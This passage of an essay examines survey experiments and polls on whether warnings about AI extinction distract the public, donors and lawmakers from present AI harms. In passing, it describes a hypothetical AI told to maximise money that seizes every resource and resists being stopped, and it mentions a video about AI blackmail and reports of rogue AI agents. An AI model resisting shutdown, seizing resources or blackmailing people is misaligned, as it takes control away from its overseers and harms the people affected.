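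Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a small experiment of this kind, though it used text. In October 2025, 403 Americans said how much each of 16 possible AI problems concerned them. About half saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text described how an AI told to make as much money as possible might take over every resource on the planet and resist being stopped.

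The longer descriptions raised average concern across the 16 problems by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, too little to distinguish from chance. This is some evidence against the idea that people would worry if the danger were explained to them. But because the result isn't statistically significant, its margin of error is at least 0.14 points, so the true effect could be twice as large. Both groups had also read something alarming about every problem, so the experiment measured only the effect of the extra detail.

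### Distracting whom from what?

Brown, Adam Conover and many others say that talk of doom distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. *Nature* published the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

The claim that doom distracts from present harms could mean at least four things. People who hear about extinction might worry less about deepfakes or biased software. Newspapers might give those subjects less space. Donors might move their money, or lawmakers might spend their time on the wrong bills. The claim can be true in some of these senses and false in others, because a person can worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings.

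Calling extinction a distraction also assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. If the danger is as large as Carlsmith thinks, some shift of attention towards it would be a correction. People who disagree about the size of the danger will therefore still disagree about whether it is a distraction, even if they agree on where the attention went.

Debunking takes up attention as well. Brown leaves the present harms that he thinks people should be discussing until a short final chapter.

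### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

The best evidence is about individual worry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They balanced the samples for sex and political views, and published their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

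Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in newspapers' tone wouldn't affect the answers. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

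The existential headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce the equivalent ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase could be due to chance.

One result favors the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four positive results could be expected by chance alone at the usual threshold. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. They asked again in the third experiment and found an increase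 of 0.11, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if existential headlines distract people in this way, the effect is probably very small.

Participants reasonably thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is slightly odd. Taken literally, those ratings would make human extinction about as bad as biased software. Some of the statements may have described something milder than extinction, or participants may have been expressing a general unease about AI without comparing the outcomes.

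Participants could also say they were worried about everything, since raising one rating didn't require lowering another. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the outcomes or sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but the article's main results are about the ratings. Participants also read just five headlines, once, which is very different from hearing about extinction for three years.

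People outside experiments also seem to hold both kinds of worry together. In Travis M.'s survey, people who were more concerned about one of the 16 problems tended to be more concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. The polling firm YouGov found that more Americans were worried about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March, and that slightly more were very worried about particular effects of AI. Neither finding proves that one fear causes the other, since some people are more anxious about technology in general, and AI was in the news for many reasons.

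Safety advocates have overstated what the experiments show. In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blogger writes that Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open how such discussion affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

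### News, money and lawmakers

Swoboda and colleagues found these wider versions of the claim largely unsupported. They concluded that attention to immediate concerns hadn't fallen and in some cases had grown alongside talk of extinction.

Web searches suggest that present harms can attract attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. That coverage seems to have prompted more searches for regulation than the statement did, though hundreds of scientists had signed it. However, search data reflect readers' interest and can't show which stories editors turned down.

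Foundations also kept funding work on present harms after the statement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current effects. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the statement may have come too late to affect the August grant.

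A group can also receive more money while its share of the total falls. Suppose donors spend $10 million on AI problems, all of it on present harms. A few years later they spend $30 million, and half goes to preventing extinction. Spending on present harms has risen by 50 percent, but its share has fallen from 100 percent to 50 percent. Both sides could cite these figures, but the figures don't show what the donors would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

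The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This helped people who share the concern get jobs at universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some of the money might otherwise have gone to causes unrelated to AI, such as preventing malaria, in which case groups working on biased software lost nothing. But officials listen to the experts who are available, so critics have a stronger case that concern about existential risk diverts officials' attention than that it diverts donations.

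Governments have differed in how much attention they give to present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to handle those problems, which is a sensible division of labor if those bodies do handle them.

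Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, makes a different complaint. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money flowing to the opposing camps has polarized the field, so policymakers see AI safety as something either to embrace or to push back against. She thinks this undermines the response to AI's effects on civil rights. That could happen without anybody forgetting about present harms, because an official could care about biased software and still oppose a bill on it if the bill looked like the other side's project.

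In a sign of cooperation, labor unions and a conservative think tank have joined safety groups in signing a declaration that calls for keeping humans in charge of AI and holding its makers accountable. Some rules would also serve both causes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Inspectors could test a model for both bias and hacking ability, though a small agency would have to decide which to test for first.

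### How the public ranks extinction

When people rate a list of worries about AI, extinction usually ranks well below more familiar problems. In Travis M.'s survey, superintelligence ranked 13th out of 16. Misinformation came first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job loss. But the average respondent was still more than "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence, and many adjacent ranks were too close to separate reliably. The only problem that clearly did not worry people was the possibility that AI systems might suffer.

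The Seismic Foundation is a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the foundation found people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, after job losses and damage to relationships. The published research, by the foundation's Trippenbach and his colleagues, is more complicated because it combines two quite different exercises.

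A June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls, including Seismic's own, in which around 60 percent were concerned about losing control of AI. On those figures, concern about loss of control is about as common as concern about relationships or jobs.

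Existential risk got its lowest ranking in the other exercise, which tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst.

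The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, not which ones frightened them. Somebody might be terrified of extinction and still see no point in writing to a senator about it. This method also forces one theme into last place, even if people find all six persuasive. And with only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can sharply lower a theme's average, as a line about a chatbot therapist did for mental health.

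Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may get noticed and then dismissed. But Drew Spartz's blackmail video on YouTube became a hit only once its title mentioned murder, so mentioning death evidently doesn't put people off clicking. The view count doesn't show whether it puts them off doing anything afterwards.

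Results in other polls vary widely with the question. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84 percent for misinformation and 83 percent for privacy. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

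Quinnipiac's question is easier to say yes to, because a person who puts the chance at 5 percent can still be very concerned about something that could happen. The poll also followed a run of news about rogue AI agents. Even then, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33 percent about AI agents doing it by themselves. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes and found that wording shifts the results there too. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 percent chose it. But in all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive.

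Despite the skeptics, the share of American liberals who worry about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent. The skeptical videos may still have limited the increase among liberals.

Fear of AI in general has become widespread, but few voters treat AI as a priority. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (October 2026) reports that people in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity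 extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

Jain reports that 25 percent of all voters expected extinction but did not make AI a top issue. That leaves about 2 percent who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Rounding could account for the difference, so expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on what people wanted politicians to work on. Some may have meant extinction in the distant future, and others may have been expressing a mood. If extinction warnings are taking lawmakers' time away from present harms, pressure from frightened voters is unlikely to be the main reason.
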